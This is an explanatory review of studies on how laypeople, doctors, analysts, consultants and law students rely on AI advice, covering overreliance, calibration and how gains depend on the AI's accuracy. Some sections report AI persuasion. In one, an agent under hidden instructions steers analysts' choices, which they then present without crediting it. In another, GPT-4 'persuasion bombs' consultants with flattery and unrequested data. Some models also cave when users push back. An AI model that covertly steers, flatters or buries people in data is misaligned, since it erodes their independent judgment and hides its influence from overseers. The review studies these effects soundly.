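People's average confidence can rise even if they feel less sure each time they overrule the AI, as long as they rarely overrule it. When the AI acted as an adviser in Li and colleagues' experiment, people's first answer already agreed with it in 69% of cases, and they switched to its answer in another 19%. They ended up disagreeing with it in only 12%. Their confidence in the final decision differed from the AI's by an average of 3.3 points when they agreed with it and 6.8 points when they didn't.

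## How do doctors and patients respond to AI advice they find convincing?

Medical studies mostly vary whether AI advice comes with an explanation, whether it cites sources, or when people see it. The studies below show how people respond to advice that seems well supported, but not how much a persuasive style adds, because none compares persuasive with neutral wording of the same advice. Laypeople who read a written explanation follow the AI more often, whether it is right or wrong. Doctors' responses vary much more. In one study, physicians gave up most of their correct answers when the AI's sources seemed to support a wrong one. In another, dermatologists ignored nine out of ten of the AI's corrections.

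### Laypeople judging photographs of moles

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), Xu, Hu and colleagues asked 623 people with no medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia DBMI, the lead author's university department. Each participant judged 12 photographs with and without AI advice. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two.

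Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence level, and one group saw nothing else. The other groups also got a heat map of the image regions that influenced the prediction, three similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. The table shows by how many percentage points the advice raised or lowered accuracy.

| What came with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
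|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations raised accuracy the most when the AI was right and lowered it the most when the AI was wrong. When the AI was wrong, they lowered accuracy significantly more than the prediction alone did (p = 0.035), but overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. As in the quiz and the fund experiment, the losses from wrong advice exceeded the gains from correct advice, partly because participants were already right about 70% of the time on their own.

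Adding a written explanation to the AI's prediction raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. At these rates, explanations improve accuracy overall if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. In this experiment, it was right five times out of six.

The AI mostly helped people avoid false alarms and did little to help them recognise cancer, although missing a cancer is the more dangerous error. Across all groups, accuracy rose by 11.1 points on harmless moles. Since half the photographs showed melanomas, the overall average implies that accuracy on those rose by only about one point.

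A separate image classifier made the diagnoses, and Xu and colleagues prompted GPT-4V to explain each result to a lay person, list only criteria it was certain of, and add nothing else. This comes close to directed persuasion because GPT-4V had to justify whatever diagnosis it received, although they did not ask it to persuade. They acknowledge that the prompt may have encouraged a confident tone. GPT-4V rarely invented features, but it often cited warning signs that were only partly visible. For example, when the classifier mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half".

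Laypeople had trouble telling good explanations from bad ones. Three dermatologists rated all the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, written explanations helped people more than heat maps or similar photographs did, and this advantage was clearest among explanations the dermatologists had rated poor. Zewe adds in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that laypeople found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. When the AI was wrong, written explanations weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

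Columbia DBMI warns that patients may arrive at an appointment convinced of an AI's wrong diagnosis, and that the doctor will then have to talk them out of it. The experiment makes this plausible but did not test it. Participants judged photographs of strangers' skin, had nothing at stake, and could not say that they would rather see a doctor.

### Did physicians resist the AI's mistakes?

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task. The physicians saw a photograph of a skin condition and typed in up to three diagnoses, without a list of options. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% with it. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy changed by about two points at most, and none of these changes was significant. The researchers conclude that physicians relied on their own expertise and resisted the AI's errors.

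The evidence that physicians resisted wrong AI advice is weaker than it seems, because few of their initial diagnoses were correct. They could often have followed the AI's mistakes without losing accuracy, by replacing one wrong diagnosis with another. Laypeople chose between only two options and began at about 70% accuracy, so any tendency to follow wrong advice directly lowered their scores.

A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more informative. The researchers called participants "deferential" if they gave no right answers on photographs that the AI got wrong. After adjustment for other differences, students were about seven percentage points more likely than physicians to be deferential. This suggests that experience offers some protection. But the measure can't distinguish people who copied the AI's error from people who would have missed the diagnosis anyway,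 and students are more likely to miss it on their own.

The physicians also left much of the AI's good advice unused. The AI was right about 80% of the time, so a physician who always listed its answer first would have had a first-choice accuracy far above 33%. When all three diagnoses are counted, the physicians' accuracy rose from 16% to about 60%, so many of them seem to have listed the AI's answer below one of their own.

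Written explanations did not improve the physicians' accuracy more than the AI's prediction alone did. Accuracy rose by 17.7 points with written explanations and by about 26 points with prediction alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the explanations may have improved calibration. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with written explanations (p = 0.018 for the difference). The same kind of text therefore seems to have made confidence a better guide to accuracy for physicians and a worse one for laypeople, at least when the AI was wrong.

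Specialists working in their own field may get more from an explanation. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with scans and a short description. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

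| Advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Gain over radiologists working alone | Radiologists who gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% (first diagnosis) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (p = 0.001) | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy, and radiologists did not follow wrong diagnoses noticeably more often than when they saw a diagnosis alone. The ranked lists were slightly longer than the step-by-step texts, so length alone can't explain why radiologists accepted more errors from the lists. Reasoning that leads from the scan to a diagnosis may give a specialist more to check than a list of possibilities.

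Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was that GPT-4 was right more often when it used it. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases on which all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong, the advantage disappeared, but few cases remained on which the AI could make much difference. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy.

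In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were also more accurate with explained predictions than with predictions alone (p = 0.013), and the gain did not detectably depend on their experience. However, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, reports that heat maps often add nothing to accuracy beyond the prediction itself and may make wrong predictions look more plausible.

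### Sources that seem to support the answer

A doctor can, in principle, check whether a citation supports a claim. Chanda and colleagues tested how doctors use citations from CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions. CORA searches clinical guidelines and a textbook, generates an answer with the language model Llama-4 Scout, and shows the passages it used. The participants were 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources. They judged whether each passage supported the answer and could then change their own.

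Over 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. Thirty-seven of the 46 physicians improved and one got worse. The study's counts imply that CORA was right about 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have done even better by copying it. The gain would probably have been smaller with a less accurate AI. A physician who always knew whether to believe CORA or their own answer would have reached 94%.

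Physicians switched to CORA's answer in 64.3% of cases where they were initially wrong and CORA was right (RAIR), and kept their own answer in 64.6% of cases where they were initially right and CORA was wrong (RSR). These rates differed greatly depending on whether the physicians thought the sources supported CORA's answer.

| Physician's view of the sources | Switched to CORA's right answer (RAIR) | Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong (RSR) |
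|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| All decisions | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

When physicians perceived support for a wrong answer, they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with two of 25 when they perceived none. Even with such small numbers, the gap is too large to put down to chance, but its size is uncertain. Allowing for the margins of error, physicians kept their right answer in 17% to 53% of cases with perceived support and in 79% to 100% without it.

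The study doesn't show that the citations caused physicians to accept CORA's wrong answers, because it didn't randomize how well the passages seemed to support those answers. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those who had already accepted it may have rated them more generously. The researchers repeatedly told participants to judge the passages separately from the answer, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. On some questions, the wrong option may also have been nearly right, making both the answer and the passages look convincing. An experiment could settle this by giving doctors the same wrong answer and randomly showing them either passages that seem to support it or irrelevant ones.

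Trusting an answer that seemed well supported was still sensible. When only one of the two initial answers, the physician's or CORA's, was right, CORA was right in 121 of the 144 cases where physicians saw support and 50 of the 75 where they didn't. Physicians ended up with the right answer in only 40 of those 75 cases, so they would have done better to follow CORA every time. Across both groups, they failed to adopt CORA's right answer 61 times and gave up their own right answer for wrong advice 17 times. If all errors count equally, underreliance was a bigger problem than overreliance.

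Doctors may handle citations differently in a clinic. Participants in the study had to rate every passage and saw the relevant sentences highlighted, whereas a busy doctor might notice only that a citation exists. The researchers also hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook, which might have made the answer seem more authoritative if shown. They chose questions from the 45% for which CORA's search had classified the evidence as sufficient, so the results don't cover questions on which its library had little evidence.

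### Dermatologists who ignored good advice

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) found almost the opposite in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. In the summer of 2023, 223 dermatologists judged whether 24 photographed skin lesions were benign or malignant. They marked each answer on a scale from 0 to 100, saw the AI's answer on the same scale, and could then change their own. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate.

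| | Küper and colleagues | Chanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Lesions in photographs | Written multiple-choice questions |
| What the AI showed | A mark on a scale | An answer with source passages |
| AI's accuracy | 79% | 87.5% |
| Physicians' accuracy, alone and with AI | 64% and 65% | 71% and 83% |
| RAIR | 10.0% | 64.3% |
| RSR | 85.6% | 64.6% |

The dermatologists in Küper's study had 1,384 chances to correct an error by accepting the AI's answer and took 139 of them. They usually kept their correct answers when the AI was wrong, but they accepted its corrections so rarely that their accuracy rose by only one percentage point. Copying the AI every time would have raised it by 15 points.

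The scoring method explains some of the contrast. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it was 61 or above for a malignant lesion, or 40 or below for a benign one. A dermatologist who moved from 20 to 55 on a malignant lesion had taken the AI seriously but was still counted as wrong. Scoring can't explain all of the contrast, though, because on average dermatologists moved only about a tenth of the way towards the AI's mark.

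The content of the advice probably mattered more. A mark at 83 on a scale gives a dermatologist no reason to look at a lesion differently, but a passage from a guideline can supply a fact the doctor didn't know. Chanda's data fit this explanation, since physicians who saw no support in CORA's sources had an RSR of 92% and a RAIR of 34%, much closer to the pattern in Küper's study.

Doctors' confidence also differs between the tasks. Dermatologists judge lesions by eye every working day and may trust their own judgment over an AI's, but they are used to looking up the details of treatments and rare diseases. Experience alone is unlikely to explain the different responses. More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI slightly less in Küper's study, but nearly half of Chanda's physicians had also worked for at least ten years since finishing their training. Attitudes may also have changed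 in the three years between the studies, as doctors became more used to language models. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributed is a matter of judgment.

The dermatologists in Küper's study who trusted the system more accepted more of its corrections (a higher RAIR) but also more of its errors (a lower RSR).

### Good calibration on average, uninformative confidence

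Roemer and colleagues gave three written rheumatology cases to 68 medical students. All of them could use websites and books, and half could also consult GPT-4o after recording a first diagnosis. The students with GPT-4o gave the correct final diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for the others. This difference overstates GPT-4o's contribution because, judging by their confidence and calibration scores, the students who got it were already right in about 46% of cases before they used it.

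These students' confidence rose from 5.2 to 7.0 out of 10 after they used GPT-4o. Their accuracy also rose, so their over-under index only moved from +0.06 (slight overconfidence) to −0.07 (slight underconfidence). By this measure, the AI did not harm their calibration, and the students without GPT-4o were overconfident by 0.28.

But while more confident students were more often right before using GPT-4o, the researchers found no relationship between confidence and accuracy afterwards. With only 34 students and three cases, the estimate is imprecise, so a moderate relationship may have remained.

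In one case, some students adopted a wrong diagnosis that GPT-4o suggested. The patient was a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, and 73.5% of the students with access to GPT-4o diagnosed her correctly on their own. GPT-4o usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a disease that begins in childhood. After using GPT-4o, the number of students who chose that diagnosis rose from one to 13, and the share who were right fell to 52.9%. Two students asked GPT-4o about the age limit for the juvenile disease and kept their correct answer.

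Across all three cases, the paper reports overreliance on 8 of 29 wrong suggestions (28%) and underreliance on 8 of 73 right ones (11%). The overreliance figure is probably too low. After using GPT-4o, 12 more students chose juvenile arthritis, so the count of eight seems to leave out students who switched from one wrong diagnosis to another.

### Advice on screen from the start

Doctors' difficulty with wrong advice predates chatbots. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine chest X-rays with a suggested diagnosis. Each doctor got accurate advice on six cases and inaccurate advice on two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled it as coming from an AI for some doctors and from an experienced radiologist for others.

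Radiologists and other doctors were both much less accurate when the advice was wrong, whether or not it was labelled as coming from an AI; the label made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but they did not follow it any less. When the advice was wrong, 28% of radiologists got both cases wrong and 28% got both right. Among the other doctors, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. Gaube and colleagues did not test any doctors without advice, so some of these doctors might have made the same mistakes alone.

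Those doctors saw the advice before forming their own view. Xu and colleagues tested whether this order matters by randomly assigning people to answer before or after seeing the AI's suggestion. People who saw the AI first then reconsidered each case with the suggestion hidden, so everyone answered twice. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders. More participants were deferential when the AI came first, by an average of 8.4 percentage points among laypeople and as much as 19 points among physicians who read written explanations.

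Xu and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI's advice first makes both laypeople and physicians more deferential. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The increase among laypeople was not statistically significant, and only about 19 physicians saw each combination of order and explanation. Each participant also saw only two or three wrong predictions, so one lucky guess could move someone out of the deferential group. *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

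During a live consultation, AI advice may appear before the doctor has had a chance to finish thinking. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. In a random selection of these, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened to the conversation and continually displayed possible diagnoses, brief reasons and questions to ask. The doctors could use no other aids, and the researchers deliberately chose difficult cases. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

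Doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it (p = 0.01). They ranked it first in 57% of consultations with the assistant and 48% without it, but this difference was not significant.

The trial measured overreliance unusually well because the assistant also ran in the background when doctors couldn't see it, so the researchers could count how often doctors reached the same wrong diagnosis by themselves. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where they could see it and 38.8% where they couldn't. The 17-point gap is a better estimate of overreliance than the 55.8% alone, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), so Cusacovich and colleagues treat overreliance as a possible risk that needs a larger trial.

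Radiologists who check mammograms for breast cancer often work in pairs, and an AI can take the place of the first reader. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested this with mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists acted as second readers, who saw the areas that either an AI or another radiologist had marked as suspicious and made the final decision. The second reader always began with somebody else's opinion, so "AI-first" means something different here than in Xu's experiment.

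Final decisions were right 80.8% of the time when an AI did the first reading and 85.0% when a human did. The difference arose mainly because the AI marked more healthy breasts as suspicious. However, the second readers' odds of overturning a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI.

This could mean that radiologists scrutinise an AI more closely than a colleague, or that the AI's mistakes were easier to see. The kind of mistake mattered, since they corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those about benign masses. Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew whether the first reader was an AI or a person, and in 13.6% when they didn't (p = 0.03). Labelling the source had made no such difference to Gaube's doctors, but Sossavi and colleagues had given their readers a summary of the AI's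 accuracy and common failures beforehand, so readers who saw the label knew which mistakes to look for.

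## How do other professionals respond when an AI argues its case?

When a decision has no clearly right answer, professionals often adopt the position an AI argues for, and few mention the AI when they explain their choice. When law students could check an AI's answers against court documents, they caught most of its mistakes and became more accurate. A study of management consultants suggests that asking a model to justify its answer is a poor way to check that answer, but the reported evidence covers what the model wrote, not how good the consultants' decisions were.

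### A coin flip for every judgment call

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 professional analysts specialising in causal inference (the statistics of cause and effect) to evaluate an advisory service for an invented farming cooperative. Farms had chosen whether to use the service, so the analysts had to separate its effect from other differences between farms. They then recommended either offering it to every farm or discontinuing it. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%.

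Each analyst worked for about an hour with Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic that writes and runs code. The task included five decisions, each with two options that a competent specialist could defend. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the decisions and their options. All three researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
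|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences between farms | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Which farms to cover | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| How to weight farms | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | Discontinue | Roll out |

These choices can change the result. A service that gets farmers to buy more fertiliser, for instance, might raise yield per hectare but lower yield per dollar spent.

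For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured. Under hidden instructions, it had to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. This setup directed the agent to persuade but, unlike the quiz and the fund experiment, did not give it wrong answers to defend.

Nobody can score such decisions as right or wrong, so accuracy and overreliance have no meaning here. Influence can still be measured, because the coin flip decided which agent each analyst had. When choosing what to measure, some analysts had an agent that favoured yield per hectare and others had one that favoured yield per cost. The analysts' own preferences should have been about equally common in both groups. If they had ignored the agent, roughly the same share of each group would have chosen yield per hectare, however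 good or bad that measure is. A gap larger than chance would produce must therefore come from the agent.

Across the four analytical decisions, the gap was 72 percentage points, and analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Both figures express the same result, because people who ignored the agent would still match a coin flip half the time:

share who chose the agent's option = (100% + 72%) ÷ 2 = 86%

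If the agent never put anyone off the option it favoured, the coin flip determined the analysts' choice in 72% of decisions, and they would have made the same choice regardless in the other 28%. The agent probably changed closer to 36% of decisions from what the analysts would have chosen alone, because the coin would have matched their own choice in about half of that 72%.

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* that the agent stated its preference before the analyst took a side on 77% of decisions. On 39%, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Many analysts probably had no opinion yet for the agent to change. But when analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. This estimate is probably imprecise because analysts took a side first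 on only about 46 of the 200 analytical decisions.

The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The agent could also affect the recommendation indirectly, because the earlier choices shape the estimated benefit of the service. In an exploratory analysis, the four earlier coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. A larger study would need to confirm this, because the four flips have 16 possible outcomes, with only about three analysts for each.

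### Deferring without making a mistake

An analyst who finds two methods equally reasonable loses little by accepting a suggestion from a colleague or an AI agent. The agent may also have improved the work in other ways. According to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. All 50 analysts in the coin-flip trial had an agent, so these figures come from a separate comparison. Differences between the people who did the analyses may explain some of the gap.

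The drawback is that a reader may mistake the agent's preference for the analyst's independent judgment. When the researchers asked analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They may not have been hiding anything, since they remembered most of their decisions accurately and an argument can be a good reason for a choice whoever thought of it first. But a manager could not have told from their explanations how much the agent had contributed.

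This matters more when many people use the same model. With no assigned preference, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of test runs. Unlike random choices, a shared default pushes all analysts in the same direction. Ten teams could then reach the same conclusion and appear to have confirmed it independently, when all ten had followed the same model's defaults.

The trial doesn't show how much of the influence came from persuasion. No analyst had an agent that presented the best case for both options, so the effect of the agent's arguments can't be separated from the effect of speaking first. Accepting the agent's choice may also have been convenient because the agent could then carry on with the work. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. More experience did not reliably reduce the agent's influence,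 though 50 people are too few to rule out the modest protection that experience seemed to give doctors. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 analysts had started.

### Consultants who asked GPT-4 to justify its answer

The analysts rarely challenged the agent. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Randazzo, Kellogg, Lifshitz and colleagues, is a study of people who did challenge an AI. Walsh describes it in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. In the study, 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, used GPT-4 to analyse an invented company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and sorted the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies into appeals to credibility, logic and emotion.

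When consultants questioned an answer, GPT-4 typically added supporting statistics and other information. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept its conclusion. Further questions produced a wider mix of tactics. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the replies included large amounts of unrequested data and analysis, which could overwhelm the consultants. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

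These counts describe GPT-4's replies. Walsh gives no figures on how often consultants changed their minds, how often GPT-4's answer was wrong, or whether the exchanges made the recommendations better or worse. The study therefore doesn't support the conclusion that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised", as Lifshitz, one of its authors, claims.

The tactics are also hard to interpret without a comparison. Many consultants had asked for clarification or justification, and a model would naturally respond with more arguments and data. Showing calculations counts as an appeal to credibility and comparing data as an appeal to logic, so even a helpful reply could contain several "tactics". A stronger test would compare replies defending right answers with those defending wrong ones. If GPT-4 defended both equally hard, consultants could not use its persistence to judge which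 answer to believe.

*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found the opposite fault in other language models, which often abandoned their answer when a user disputed it. On average, they adopted the user's position in about 56% of cases after a fully reasoned rebuttal, and just asking "Are you sure?" had a similar effect. Whether a model changes its answer or defends it may therefore depend on the model and on how the user phrases the challenge. In both cases, checking evidence outside the conversation is more reliable than questioning the model.

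### Law students who could check the documents

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested an AI that makes such evidence easy to find. A court issues a default judgment in favor of the person who sued when the other side does not respond. In debt cases at the Los Angeles court they studied, only 6% of defendants respond. Court attorneys have an average of four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements, such as whether the debt is too old to sue over. The researchers audited 188 default judgments the court had granted and found that 4% of the cases had defects serious enough to have prevented the judgment.

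Their assistant, built on GPT-4.1, first extracts relevant quotes and tables from the case files. Software checks each one against the files and discards any it can't find. The model then recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" for each requirement, with a brief explanation and links to the evidence. One explanation gives the date of a debtor's last payment and quotes the sentence that states it. This is close to what the earlier sections call neutral advice.

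The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant, after 80 minutes of training. Each student had up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases. The researchers scored the students' answers against the majority view of three trained annotators.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit for suing | 78% | 87% | 88% |
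| Amount of the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Average of all seven requirements | 88.4% | 92.7% | 93.7% |

Students with the assistant were 5.3 points more accurate and took 25.9% less time per requirement. They also did slightly better on average than the assistant alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their average confidence rose by 2.2 points out of 100, which was not significant either. If we read these ratings as probabilities, students were underconfident both with and without the assistant, so the assistant didn't create the overconfidence seen in the film experiments.

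The assistant gave about 100 wrong recommendations across 1,428 decisions, and students caught most of them. Worledge and colleagues count a decision as overreliance when a student accepted a wrong recommendation on a requirement that an unaided student had judged correctly in the same case. This happened in a few cases for several requirements. Because the measure compares two different students, it can't show that the assistant persuaded anyone to abandon a correct answer.

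Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Students alone rejected eight of the 11 cases with defects that should have blocked a judgment entirely, and students with the assistant rejected nine. The gain was larger for defects that should have reduced the amount owed, where students rejected 17 of 18 cases with the assistant and 11 without it. Court staff might respond differently, because they tend to miss defects rather than raise false alarms. They had rejected none of the 92 requests in one random sample, although six had defects that should have blocked a judgment. The students also had more time than court staff and an explicit checklist, and they used the assistant for only a few hours.

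### Why did the students catch mistakes when the analysts deferred?

The students followed the AI about as often as the analysts did. Their answers were 93.7% correct and the assistant's were 92.7% correct, so the two could have disagreed on at most 13.6% of decisions. Reliance was therefore at least 86%, the same figure as in the agent trial. But the unaided students' answers must have matched the assistant's at least 81% of the time, because both were usually right. The analysts would have matched the coin flip only 50% of the time without the agent's influence, so the same rate of reliance can reflect shared knowledge in one task and deference in another.

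The tasks also differed in how easily people could check the advice. Worledge and colleagues suggest that AI help is most promising when people can verify an answer faster than they can find one. A highlighted sentence can show when a debtor last paid, but nothing in the cooperative's data can show whether yield per hectare matters more than yield per cost. In Chanda's dermatology study, physicians often accepted wrong answers that the sources seemed to support, so providing sources doesn't guarantee good checking. A medical guideline may need more interpretation than a payment date. The court experiment didn't test the assistant without quotes, so how much the quotes helped is unknown.

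The students' website also asked for a separate decision on every requirement, which made each one hard to overlook, whereas the analysts could let a choice pass by continuing to work. The court assistant was trying to find the right answer, while the agent's preferences had been set by coin flip. Any of these differences could have contributed, and no study has varied them one at a time.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) offers some evidence that delegating more work to an AI makes checking it harder. Twenty professionals thought aloud while using an AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company uses in hiring. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts finished less but more often broke the problem into parts and scrutinised the agent's output. The participants chose how much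 to delegate, so people who understood the problem poorly may have delegated more.

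## How can reported accuracy gains be inflated?

A reported accuracy gain depends heavily on how often the AI was right in the study. The dermatology physicians who gained almost 12 percentage points from an AI's advice would probably have gained about half as much from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Gains can also look larger than they are because of the comparison researchers use, the cases they choose and whether they let people decline to answer. Other design choices, such as testing people with an adviser that is always wrong, exaggerate the harm from AI advice.

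### The same physicians with a less accurate AI

In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw an AI's answers and sources. The paper does not separate the decisions on which the AI was right from those on which it was wrong, but this can be calculated from its counts.

| | Decisions | Right before advice | Right after advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
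| AI right | 644 | 473 (73.4%) | 577 (89.6%) | +16.1 points |
| AI wrong | 92 | 48 (52.2%) | 31 (33.7%) | −18.5 points |
| All decisions | 736 | 521 (70.8%) | 608 (82.6%) | +11.8 points |

Each piece of wrong advice did slightly more damage than each piece of right advice did good. The overall gain was large because the AI was right seven times as often as it was wrong. If a is the AI's accuracy and physicians respond to right and wrong advice as they did in the study, then:

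gain = (a × 16.15) − ((1 − a) × 18.48)

At the AI's actual accuracy of 87.5%, this gives the reported gain of 11.8 points. At 70% accuracy the gain falls to 5.8 points, and at about 53% it disappears.

The calculation assumes that physicians would trust a weaker AI just as much. If they noticed its mistakes and became warier, they would lose less from its wrong advice but also gain less from its right advice. The calculation also assumes that the questions the AI gets wrong would stay as hard for physicians as they were in the study. A weaker AI would probably miss some easier questions too, and on those its wrong advice could change more answers that physicians initially got right. If we instead assume that physicians alone are right 70.8% of the time, whether the AI is right or wrong, and keep their switching rates the same, the gain at 70% AI accuracy is 5.0 points and the break-even accuracy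 is 58%.

The estimate of harm is also based on only 17 lost answers. Its margin of error alone means the break-even point could be anywhere from about 40% to 62%. The exact figures are uncertain, but the gain would clearly shrink if the AI were less accurate.

Readers of other studies can rarely make this calculation. Chanda and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of language models in healthcare, over 95% of which used accuracy as their main measure. Some experiments leave out wrong advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, the AI's advice was always correct so that the researchers could isolate the effect of sometimes withholding it. This design suits their question, but it can't detect overreliance because following the advice never leads anyone to a wrong answer.

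### Assisted people lost on every wrong answer

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) found the same split in data that Bansal and colleagues published in 2021. Participants judged whether reviews of books or beers were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Of the 1,621 participants, 283 worked alone. The others saw the AI's answer, its confidence and an explanation before they responded.

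| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 87.7% | 81.5% | 58.2% |
| AI alone | 84.0% | 84.0% | 65.0% |
| People with AI | 91.2% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| Change when the AI was right | +6.3 points | +11.3 points | +24.7 points |
| Change when the AI was wrong | −10.9 points | −13.2 points | −14.2 points |
| AI accuracy at which the gain disappears | 63% | 54% | 37% |

The last row applies the same break-even calculation to Riedl and Weidmann's figures. On all three tasks, people with AI did better than people alone and the AI alone, as Bansal and colleagues had reported. But assisted people did worse than unaided people on each of the 23 questions the AI got wrong across the three tasks.

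The original analysis also treated the questions as fixed, although the LSAT questions are meant to represent logical reasoning in general. Riedl and Weidmann tested whether people with AI would still beat the better of people alone and AI alone on different questions of the same kind. The advantage held for book reviews (3.6 points) and beer reviews (4.8 points). On the LSAT it was similar, at 4.2 points, but much less certain, with a range from −2.1 to 9.9, so the claim of complementarity does not reliably extend to new LSAT questions. There were only 20 LSAT questions, and recruiting more people would not have made up for having so few.

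Participants also differed in how readily they deferred to the AI, and on two of the three tasks these differences were almost as large as their differences in judgment. Someone who defers readily will look skilled when the AI is usually right and careless when it isn't, so an employer who ranked staff by their accuracy with one AI might get a different ranking with another.

### A possible exception in conversation

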